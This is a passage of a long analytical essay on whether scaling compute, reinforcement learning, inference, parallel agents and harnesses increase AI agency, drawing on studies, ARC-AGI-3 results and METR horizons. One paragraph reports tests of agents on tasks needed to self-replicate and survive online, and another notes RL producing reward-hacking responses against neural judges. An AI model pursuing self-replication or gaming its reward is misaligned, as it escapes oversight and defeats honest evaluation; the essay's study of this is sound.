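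This supports the scaling argument less than it seems to. Intrinsic performance is an amount of compute, so the best agents improve in step with compute by definition. A developer can use the law to divide a budget between model size and experience, but not to predict what score a larger budget will achieve. That prediction requires a score that varies smoothly with compute, and Hilton and colleagues found one in only a couple of cases. In CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails, ten times the compute cut the ratio of failures to successes to about 40 per cent of its former value in easy mode and 33 per cent in hard mode. In Dota 2, a standard skill rating followed the law up to high levels of play and then departed from it, perhaps because those models were approaching the best they could do.

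Later work has filled part of this gap. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rates single agents on a version of the Elo scale from chess and finds that the rating rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The researchers could reliably extrapolate this trend up to a hundredfold increase in compute, and used it to plan a training run of 10¹⁹ operations that set a record of 54.0 per cent on Craftax, a difficult game benchmark.

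Hilton and colleagues' finding about delayed rewards bears most directly on agency. When a reward arrives long after the actions that led to it, the training algorithm cannot identify which actions produced it, so it also credits irrelevant ones. This adds noise, and averaging the noise out takes more experience. In the digit task, they varied how far back the algorithm assigned credit, from 1 step to 256. The experience needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy was roughly a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to that distance. A task ten times as long would then need at most about ten times the experience, which is a large increase but not a prohibitive one. However, the digits in this task are independent of one another, so the agent never has to explore or build on earlier steps, and real long tasks probably need more experience than this relationship predicts.

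The other study that Chan and colleagues cited, DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), comes closer to what they mean by agency. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in a simulated world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, an arena with objects in it, and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere touches a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. Some of the rules are hidden, so the agent has to discover them by experiment. It gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones, while its parameters stay fixed. On 30 hand-written tasks outside its training set, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as fast as human players did.

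Three kinds of scaling raised AdA's scores. Increasing the main component of its network from 6 million to 265 million parameters helped, especially when the agent had more attempts to adapt. Lengthening its memory from 600 to 4,200 time steps had a similar effect. Increasing the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion also helped, more so for the larger of two networks. All three changes helped most on the tasks where the agent did worst. An agent that can work out unknown rules needs less instruction, so these results are direct evidence that scale can increase one of the four characteristics of agency. The evidence on long-term planning is weaker because each attempt lasted only 10 to 40 seconds.

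The scaling worked only with the right methods, though. A standard recurrent network of the same total size failed to adapt until it was given an attention mechanism, the central component of a transformer. Agents that practised on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than those whose curriculum favoured tasks at the edge of their ability. The larger networks also began by imitating a smaller, already trained agent. When the team took into account the amount of computation used, the largest network was not always the best choice. These methods contributed as much as scaling did to AdA, which Chan and colleagues describe as the result of "scaling up a particular approach".

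### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Hilton and colleagues and the AdA team trained their networks from scratch, which is one reason the networks needed so much experience. Hilton and colleagues estimate that even an infinitely large network of their type would need 100 to 1,000 times as much practice at Dota 2 as a person. Pretraining already gives a language model a great deal of knowledge, so it has less to learn through RL.

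*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the training procedure for the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in unusual detail. Each round has four steps.

1. Attempt. The model receives a question, usually in mathematics or programming, and writes 16 separate responses, each with some reasoning followed by an answer.
2. Check. A program compares the answer with the known solution, or compiles the code and runs it on test cases.
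3. Reward. Each response earns a reward for being correct and another for following the required format.
4. Update. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in better-than-average responses more likely and those in worse-than-average responses less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on the response's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Here r_i is the reward for response i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards for that question. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and, leaving aside the format reward, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. A rare success therefore has a large effect. If all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns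 nothing from the question. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, much as AdA needed its curriculum.

During pretraining, the model predicts each token from text that somebody else wrote, whereas during RL it continues from its own text, including its mistakes, and the reward depends on how the whole attempt ends. This difference matters for long tasks. Going back to check a calculation, for example, uses tokens but makes a correct answer more likely, so RL strengthens the habit even if no one has shown the model an example. The same procedure trains an agent if the model writes commands to a computer instead of algebra and the checker tests the resulting program.

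RL also bears on two of the other characteristics of agency. It trains the model to maximise an explicit reward, which is close to the definition of goal-directedness. Because the reward depends on the result and doesn't specify the method, RL also trains the model to cope with underspecified goals.

The procedure has two weaknesses. It spreads one reward over thousands of tokens, so unnecessary steps on the way to a correct answer become more likely too. Hilton and colleagues studied this credit problem. The procedure also depends on a checker that the model cannot exploit. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because long training runs tend to produce responses that earn a high reward without solving the problem. Rules and test cases are harder to exploit, but they exist only for tasks with a definite answer.

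### A new quantity to scale

OpenAI introduced o1, the first prominent model of this kind, in September 2024. On AIME, a competition for top American high-school mathematicians, its predecessor GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems and o1 solved 74 per cent. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes this to RL that taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy rose steadily with more compute for RL and with more time spent thinking about each problem.

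DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 rounds of training and about 5.3 million responses. Its responses grew longer throughout, although the reward did not favour length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. After 8,200 rounds, DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and length jumped.

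*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that all this took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute that DeepSeek spent on pretraining. An increase of 62 percentage points with so little extra compute plainly came from a change in method. OpenAI's pretraining loss was no lower for o1 than for GPT-4o, which also suggests that the method made the difference. Mathematics problems do not test agency, but the improvement extended beyond them, since METR's time horizon for o1 was ten times that of GPT-4.

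Once the method worked, developers scaled it. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for RL grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, with a similar increase between two generations of xAI's Grok. Chan and colleagues expected more agency from continued scaling "even absent significant technical breakthroughs", and whether o1 fits that expectation depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Chain-of-thought reasoning and RL on language models both existed before 2023, but it took another year or more for anyone to combine them in a form that kept improving with compute. The episode gives some support to both sides, because developers would have missed most of the gain by only enlarging their models, but the new method would have been of little use without a large pretrained model.

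### Curves with a ceiling

By 2025, developers were spending heavily on RL without anything like the scaling laws they had for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for one. They trained language models on mathematics problems and measured the share of new problems, from the same collection, that each model solved as training went on. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

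R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R_0 is the success rate at the start and R_C is the rate after using compute C. A is the ceiling, the rate the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve climbs. In one fit B is about 2, so the model has made 80 per cent of its possible gain at twice C_mid and 94 per cent at four times C_mid, and further compute can add only the remaining 6 per cent.

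The formula separates choices that raise the ceiling from those that only help the model reach it sooner. The largest single improvement came from more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. It helped because the software that generates responses and the software that updates the model round numbers slightly differently, which distorts training. The choice of loss function, which converts advantages into updates, also raised the ceiling. Keeping the processors busier left the ceiling almost unchanged but let the model reach it with less compute.

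Some changes that raise a model's performance ceiling also slow its early progress. Longer responses and larger batches of problems both had this effect. A laboratory that compares methods only in short runs may therefore choose the wrong one, unless it fits a curve to the results and extrapolates. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Each removal hardly changed the ceiling and mostly affected how fast the model improved.

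In its largest test, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted a performance curve to the first half of the run. The second half followed the prediction closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. This is an advance in predictability, but the predictions extend to only two or three times the compute used for the fit, and they use the beginning of a run to predict the end of the same run. A pretraining scaling law uses small, cheap models to predict the performance of an expensive one before its training starts. Unstable training recipes did not follow their curves as well, so a developer needs a stable recipe before the forecasts become reliable.

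The ceiling also complicates the idea that more compute means more agency. It applies to a fixed model and set of training problems, so once a run is near it, the developer has to change something else. One option is to scale the model. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one's performance with a sixth of its RL compute. Another option is a better method, as with the arithmetic. Khatri and colleagues tested mathematics and some programming but left "agentic interaction" to future work, so their curves do not show how RL compute affects how long a task an agent can complete.

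### New abilities or better use of old ones?

A ceiling on gains from RL would make sense if RL mainly taught models to use abilities they already had, and some experiments suggest it does. With one attempt at each problem, RL-trained models beat the base models they came from, but with a thousand attempts, the base models sometimes solve more problems.

For example, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1 per cent of the time. Over 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. After RL, it solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Its average success rate has risen from 1 to 45 per cent, but the share of problems it can solve in 1,024 attempts has fallen to half.

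In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this pattern was the most common outcome in Qwen and Gemma models, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, training Qwen on mathematics raised its success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on a single attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024 attempts. They also compared Qwen's strategies before and after training, using 16 responses from each version to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7 per cent of its responses used a strategy absent from the base model's responses to the same question. Sixteen responses are too few to show that the base model would never have used these strategies, so RL may have made rare strategies more common.

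Cheng and colleagues trained for only 200 rounds. Khatri and colleagues mention a longer project, ProRL, in which a small model trained for 16,000 GPU-hours reportedly developed strategies beyond those of its base model. Whether RL creates new strategies may therefore depend on how long it runs.

Whether RL teaches a model new strategies or makes existing ones more reliable matters less for agency than for mathematics. An agent changing a company's database usually gets one attempt, so a strategy that works once in a thousand tries is of little use. Raising its success rate to nine in ten makes the system more agentic, even if the base model already contained the strategy. A bigger concern is whether gains from RL transfer to other tasks. Training on the same mathematics problems changed Qwen's and Gemma's performance in opposite directions on many other tasks, and adding programming problems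 improved Qwen's programming but not its general performance. The curves that Cheng and colleagues fitted to RL compute also predicted later performance better in some domains than in others. More RL on tasks that are easy to check doesn't guarantee better performance on the long, messy tasks where agency would matter most.

### What a unit of RL compute buys

The strongest doubts about RL as a route to further progress concern how much compute it needs. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), begins with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, one showing accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute and the other showing it rising with thinking time. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but Ord inferred from the spacing that each covers a hundredfold increase. A hundred times the thinking raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, whereas a hundred times the RL compute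 raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the RL compute. In a later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute had a similar effect, raising accuracy from about 26 to 88 per cent.

By this estimate, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute. To compare RL with pretraining, Ord uses two outside estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, so an equal jump through RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

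RL has been good value despite this, because spending on it started from almost nothing. If RL compute rises from 1 to 10 per cent of pretraining compute, the total cost of training rises by only about a tenth. But once RL costs as much as pretraining, which a chart from xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive overall. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase after GPT-5. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, a preprint of the same argument, concludes that most further gains from this approach will require longer reasoning, which makes each use of the model more expensive.

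Ord attributes this to how little information RL gives a model to learn from. In an earlier essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, he considers tasks at the limit of current ability, which may take a million tokens to attempt. If the only feedback is success or failure, the model learns at most one bit from the attempt, while pretraining provides something to learn at every token. He estimates that RL yields about a millionth as much information per operation as pretraining, and expects the gap to widen as developers train agents for longer tasks, which require more computation for each piece of feedback. This is a serious problem for the claim that scaling RL is an easy way to increase agency.

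The numbers are not necessarily fixed. They come mostly from one mathematics competition and one company's charts. The information argument also fails to explain the most important feature of those charts, the shallower slope of the RL curve. If RL simply needed a constant multiple of the compute, its curve would lie further to the right but climb just as steeply. Longer responses may account for part of the difference in slope. If response length grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, total compute grows as the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many rounds. One bit of information about whether a program works may also be worth more to an agent than many bits about which synonym an author chose.

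The results of Khatri and colleagues are hard to reconcile with a single exchange rate. In a run with B = 2, a model goes from 20 to 80 per cent of its possible gain with four times the compute, far less than 10,000 times. Both findings may hold, because Ord compares accuracy over a huge range of compute and across two models, while Khatri and colleagues follow one run towards its own ceiling. OpenAI's gentle slope could combine several steep curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last because of a better method, a stronger base model or harder problems. If so, Ord is right that more of the same RL soon brings little improvement, but developers can avoid the limit as long as they keep finding ways to raise the ceiling.

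Developments since October 2025 don't settle the question. Time horizons kept growing, but developers have not published enough about their RL compute to show how much it contributed, and OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again in early 2026.

### Longer thinking and more attempts

Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses when working on a task. RL and inference are hard to separate because RL made long reasoning useful. Ord finds that in the first move from base models to reasoning models, most of the gain came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, and a smaller part from better reasoning at a given length. Ord regards the longer reasoning as giving the model more time without making it more intelligent. Training costs barely rose, but the cost of using a model at its best rose thirtyfold. A developer pays for training once, while each task adds to the cost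 of inference.

More time to reason may be enough to make a model more agentic, as Chan and colleagues define agency. A model that can keep track of a problem over 60,000 tokens of reasoning can take more of its earlier decisions into account, which long-term planning requires. The user also has to supply fewer intermediate steps.

A developer can also spend inference compute on more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1 per cent, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. The developer then needs a way to identify the successful attempt. On AIME, o1 solved 74 per cent of problems with a single response, 83 per cent when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000.

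If o1's errors were independent and it had a 74 per cent chance of solving every problem, the majority answer from 64 responses would almost always be right. It was right only 83 per cent of the time because o1 repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to some problems, and sampling more responses doesn't help with those.

OpenAI entered a further-trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Allowed 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, compared with 156 if OpenAI had chosen the submissions at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without any selection strategy, because the contest's grader identified the correct programs. Most jobs have no such grader, and an agent cannot send an email or delete a file 10,000 times to see which version works best. Repeated attempts therefore help more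 when an agent can practise in a copy of the real environment than when its actions have direct effects.

### Many agents at once

Companies have begun to run large numbers of agents in parallel and let them share work. In 2026, OpenAI announced that around 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. If adding agents is enough to make such groups more capable, anyone with enough processors could increase capability without improving the model.

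The futurist Ramez Naam argued against this in an October 2026 essay that the blog Noahpinion republished. He accepts that more agents get through a list of separate problems faster, but finds that adding agents does much less to help a group solve harder problems. His argument depends on how output grows with the number of agents. If it grows as the square root of the number, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With an exponent of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024. If returns are logarithmic, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount of output. Naam concludes that the clearest evidence from larger teams shows returns that are logarithmic or worse, and that some groups may stop improving.

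He also cites internal OpenAI figures showing that tokens used per researcher rose 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If the relationship were a power law, its exponent would be about 0.1. But the comparison is loose, because researchers use tokens for many things besides starting experiments, and a shortage of processors can limit the number of experiments however many agents are available to design them.

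The Navier–Stokes result is the most striking evidence on the other side. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to about a hundred years of agent time, which no single agent could have supplied in a useful period. Naam replies that we know how many agents were running but not what the additional ones contributed. Running the same model in groups of 100 and 1,000 for comparison would answer this. The programming contest also counts against the idea that returns quickly vanish, since going from 50 submissions to 10,000 added 149 points. But those were independent attempts with a reliable grader, and Naam's doubts are mainly about hard problems that agents have to solve together. He acknowledges that there is less experimental data than he would like.

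Parallel agents could help with long tasks by checking one another, which these comparisons don't measure. An agent that gets 99 per cent of steps right completes a 69-step job half the time. If three such agents vote on every step and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 steps, and the group completes a job of about 2,300 steps half the time, using three times the compute per step. Copies of one model share many of their errors, as o1's results on AIME show, so the real gain would be much smaller. Agents built on different models, or given different information, should share fewer errors.

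## What increases agency without more scale, and what might scale not supply?

Letting three agents vote changes the harness, the software that turns a model's text into actions, but not the model's parameters. If a better harness makes a system more agentic, agency can grow without further training, and people who can't afford to train a leading model can help increase it.

### What a harness adds

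Besides running the agent's loop, most harnesses offer tools, which are programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a command line. Many also provide a memory, often just a folder of notes that the model can write to and read later. They also manage the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once, by cutting or summarising the record of a job when it no longer fits. Tools increase directness of impact, one of Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency. Memory and context management affect long-term planning, since a decision in the fifth hour of a job can depend on what happened in the first only if the model can still read something about it.

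AutoGPT popularized the idea of building an agent around an existing model in the spring of 2023. It prompted GPT-4 to divide a goal into sub-tasks, then rank, store and carry them out, and gave it internet access. Another agent, Reflexion, had GPT-4 write down after each attempt how it could have done better, and showed it the note the next time. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working code in a library and used it to build more complicated actions.

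*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed these early agents. The agents did better than the model alone, but still couldn't do much unsupervised. In one test, four agent designs attempted tasks that a program would need to do to copy itself and survive on the internet. The agents could find a password in a file system, but none could set up a Bitcoin wallet.

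Current coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, keep the loop but leave much more of the organising to the model. In one harness that let it run code, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own tools for each puzzle game it played. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In 2023, a programmer would have had to build most of those tools into the harness.

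### Pricing a harness in training compute

To compare such improvements with one another and with scaling, Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C. This measure resembles Hilton and colleagues' intrinsic performance, which also measured skill by the compute needed to reach it.

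Their example for agents is LATS, a harness that searches through possible actions as a chess program searches through moves. At each of eight stages, it has the model generate five candidates and reflect on each, which takes 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 calls to the model. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. GPT-4 had probably taken about ten times as much compute to train, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 10. Other techniques did as well or better. A 6-billion-parameter model beat one with 175 billion on school mathematics when a second model chose the best of its 100 answers, a gain of more than 26. Most of the techniques they studied gave a gain above 5, and adapting the model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as its original training.

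The individual numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from other people's published results. By extrapolating from those results, they estimated that one technique was equivalent to 1.2 million times the compute on a mathematics benchmark, and they admit that some of these estimates look implausible. A technique that matches extra compute on one benchmark is also less useful overall than the extra compute would be, because a calculator improves a model's sums and little else, whereas more training helps with almost everything. LATS shifted some of the compute from training to use, and HumanEval tests single functions, so a gain of 10 there is weak evidence of improvement on long tasks.

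The more important caveat for the scaling argument is that many of these techniques work only on models that are already large. For example, chain-of-thought prompting helps large models more than small ones. Someone building a harness in 2023 therefore relied on scaling that others had paid for.

### A test with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent case for separating a model from its harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes it as a set of turn-based games that test how well an agent acts in an unfamiliar environment. The agent gets a coloured grid and some possible actions. It has to discover what the actions do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. This is close to what Chan and colleagues call underspecification, since the user supplies neither the method nor the goal.

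An agent's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many moves it takes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, each level earns (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25 per cent for that level, and ten times as many gets 1 per cent. At release, the baseline was the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. Humans can solve every game, but an ordinary person would score well below 100 per cent, and OpenAI puts the average tester at about 48 per cent on the public games.

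Every leading model scored below 1 per cent in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was highest in the figures ARC Prize first published, at 0.37 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 was highest after a revision in April, at 0.50 per cent. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* records the next scores as 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and its report on Astra document the two large jumps that followed. ARC Prize does not publish the semi-private games mentioned below.

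| Model | Result from | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | OpenAI's | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
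| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The two public results for GPT-5.6 Sol come from the same model on the same games, so its training can't explain the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to information the standard harness discarded. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only the moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame is a 64-by-64 grid of cells, so the model could see only about the last 40 frames.

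OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from move to move and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the record and continues from the summary. The score roughly tripled, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a better score, but it did not build anything special for the games. It sells both settings to any customer and trains its models to work under those conditions. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts this in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he allows general settings that every user can have but rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

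An earlier test shows why he draws the line there. With a harness that researchers had built by hand for one known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game but zero on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained the researchers' understanding of the first game, and none of it transferred. The high score should not count as greater agency in the system, whereas remembering its own plans would help a system in almost any job.

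### How much of the jump was the model?

Press coverage often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that its own coverage did too. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7, a very large improvement that does not depend on OpenAI's context management. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports researchers' warnings that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation, but this objection has little force against the 62.7 per cent score.

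ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. On the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5 per cent at the low setting to 62.7 at the maximum. With OpenAI's context management, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent at every level, and even the run with reasoning switched off beat the best standard run by 34 points. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Better memory replaced much of the inference compute here, because a model that remembers the rules mostly doesn't need the extra reasoning it would otherwise use to rediscover them before every move.

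None of this shows how much scaling contributed, and outsiders cannot tell without knowing the training compute of Astra and its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is too broad to isolate the effect of scale. OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling quickly over the same months, so a bigger or better pretrained model may have contributed a lot. The result does rule out the strong claim, which sceptics could still make in March, that systems built on large language models cannot explore an unfamiliar environment and plan in it.

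Practice on similar games is another possible cause. Companies trained the mid-2026 models after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzles, Claude Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this is consistent with training on puzzles of the same genre, although the test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

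The latest work on the benchmark is at the opposite end of the cost range. Entrants to its prize competition must use open-weight models on one graphics processor, offline, for at most nine hours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a November paper on one such entry, argues that performance depends on perception rather than planning. The Decoder had drawn the opposite conclusion from the hand-made harness, since Opus 4.6 could evidently perceive the game that the harness helped it play. Both conclusions may be right for the systems they describe, because a small model may fail to make sense of the grid. But the disagreement leaves some doubt about how far a rising score measures planning.

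### Learning after training has ended

Astra's memory lasts for one game. A person who plays a hundred games, or works at a firm for six months, gets better in ways no one has to write down. Researchers call the equivalent in AI continual learning, in which a system keeps gaining knowledge and skill from its work after release without losing what it knew before. Today's language models mostly don't do this, because a company trains the parameters, fixes them and sells the same model to everyone.

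Sutton, whose 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" did much to justify faith in computation, thinks this is a fundamental flaw. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that language models learn to imitate what people say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn from what happens after it acts. He thinks next-token prediction gives a model no goal in the world, so it cannot find out that it was wrong. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds a milder view. He has said that one or two breakthroughs may still be missing and has named continual learning as one of the gaps, but he also wants to push scaling as far as it will go.

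Reinforcement learning addresses half of Sutton's complaint, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. But that learning stops when the model is released. The method is far too inefficient to continue on the job, since DeepSeek needed millions of responses to train a model this way, while a new employee can learn from deleting the wrong file once.

The main reply is that a harness can supply the memory. Voyager's code library was an early example. Bedi (2026) went further in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, having GPT-5.6 write manuals about the public games and giving them to a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which then scored 96.42. The smaller model gained from another system's experience with no change to its parameters. However, Bedi was promoting a product, and a player who reads a manual no longer has to discover the rules, which is most of what the games test.

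Notes also have limits that changes to parameters might not. Each compaction loses some information. If each summary preserves a given detail with 95 per cent probability, that detail has a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty summaries. Some skills are also hard to put into words. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes how programmers in the 1970s interviewed doctors about how they recognised infections and turned the answers into rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not explain. But a model that changes its own parameters while in use may overwrite old abilities, and it is no longer the version that the developer tested for safety.

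How much continual learning, in Sutton's sense, matters for agency depends on how much of a long job can only be learned by doing it. That may be very little for a mathematical proof, but it is probably a great deal for running a sales department. ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle the question because its games are short. A useful test would give an agent the same kind of work at one firm for six months and compare its last week with its first. If notes alone produced most of the improvement that a human employee shows, continual learning would be helpful but not necessary.

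### Does an agent need a model of the world?

Before leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that scaling language models alone would not produce human-level AI. He attributes the problem to their having to predict the next token exactly. A system that learned from video in the same way would use most of its capacity to predict details such as the precise position of every leaf. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, leaving out detail that doesn't matter. An agent with such a model could predict the results of several actions and choose one before acting. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved objects it had never encountered on command, and LeCun has founded a company, AMI Labs, to develop the approach.

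As evidence, he and others point to how little experience people need. Transformer's reporter qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 130,000 times as much. The comparison understates the learner's experience, because it leaves out some fifteen years of seeing and moving before the first lesson. It also counts against the idea that learning from experience is enough, because Waymo's system is not a language model and does learn that way.

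Astra is the strongest evidence so far against LeCun's view. Its notes from the games are compact models of a small world, recording where objects are, how they interact and which sequence of changes will open the way. ARC Prize compared its move counts with those of the median person who completed each level. At maximum effort, with OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer moves on 96 per cent of the levels and about half as many on average. A network trained to predict tokens can evidently acquire a working model of cause and effect from less experience of a game than people need.

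But these worlds are unusually easy to put into symbols. The games consist of discrete cells with fixed rules, each action always has the same result, and there is always a definite way to win. ARC Prize says they do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. LeCun's argument was mainly about physical environments, and it remains open for those. An agent that handles invoices and source code may never face the difficulty he describes.

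### The gap between half the time and nearly always

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, as he has for years, that larger networks will keep failing unpredictably, especially in situations that differ from their training data, and that only new architectures will fix this. The essay relies mainly on executives' statements, which are weak evidence. Time horizons at different success rates are more direct evidence on this point.

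METR's curve relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The fivefold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the 50% and 80% horizons makes k about 0.86. Extending the curve gives a 90% horizon of about h/13 and a 99% horizon of about h/200. Claude Opus 4.6, with its uncertain 50% horizon of 12 hours, would then complete 2.4-hour tasks 80% of the time, 56-minute tasks 90% of the time, and 3.5-minute tasks 99% of the time.

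If scaling raises all these horizons in proportion, it will close the gap eventually. Going from three and a half minutes to an eight-hour day at 99 per cent success takes a little over seven doublings, or about four years at METR's older rate of one every seven months. It looks much harder with methods held fixed, requiring roughly 50,000 times the training compute on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8. Both figures extrapolate a fitted curve far beyond the data, and METR's suite has too few tasks to measure 99 per cent success directly. Still, they suggest why a system can look superb in a demonstration and remain unsuitable for work that nobody checks.

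If every step carried the same small risk of failure, the 99% horizon would be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, or ten minutes for Opus 4.6. The real gap between the two horizons is wider because some tasks contain a step that the model almost always fails. A person who meets such a step will usually ask someone, learn it and succeed the next time, so continual learning might improve reliability more than another round of pretraining would.

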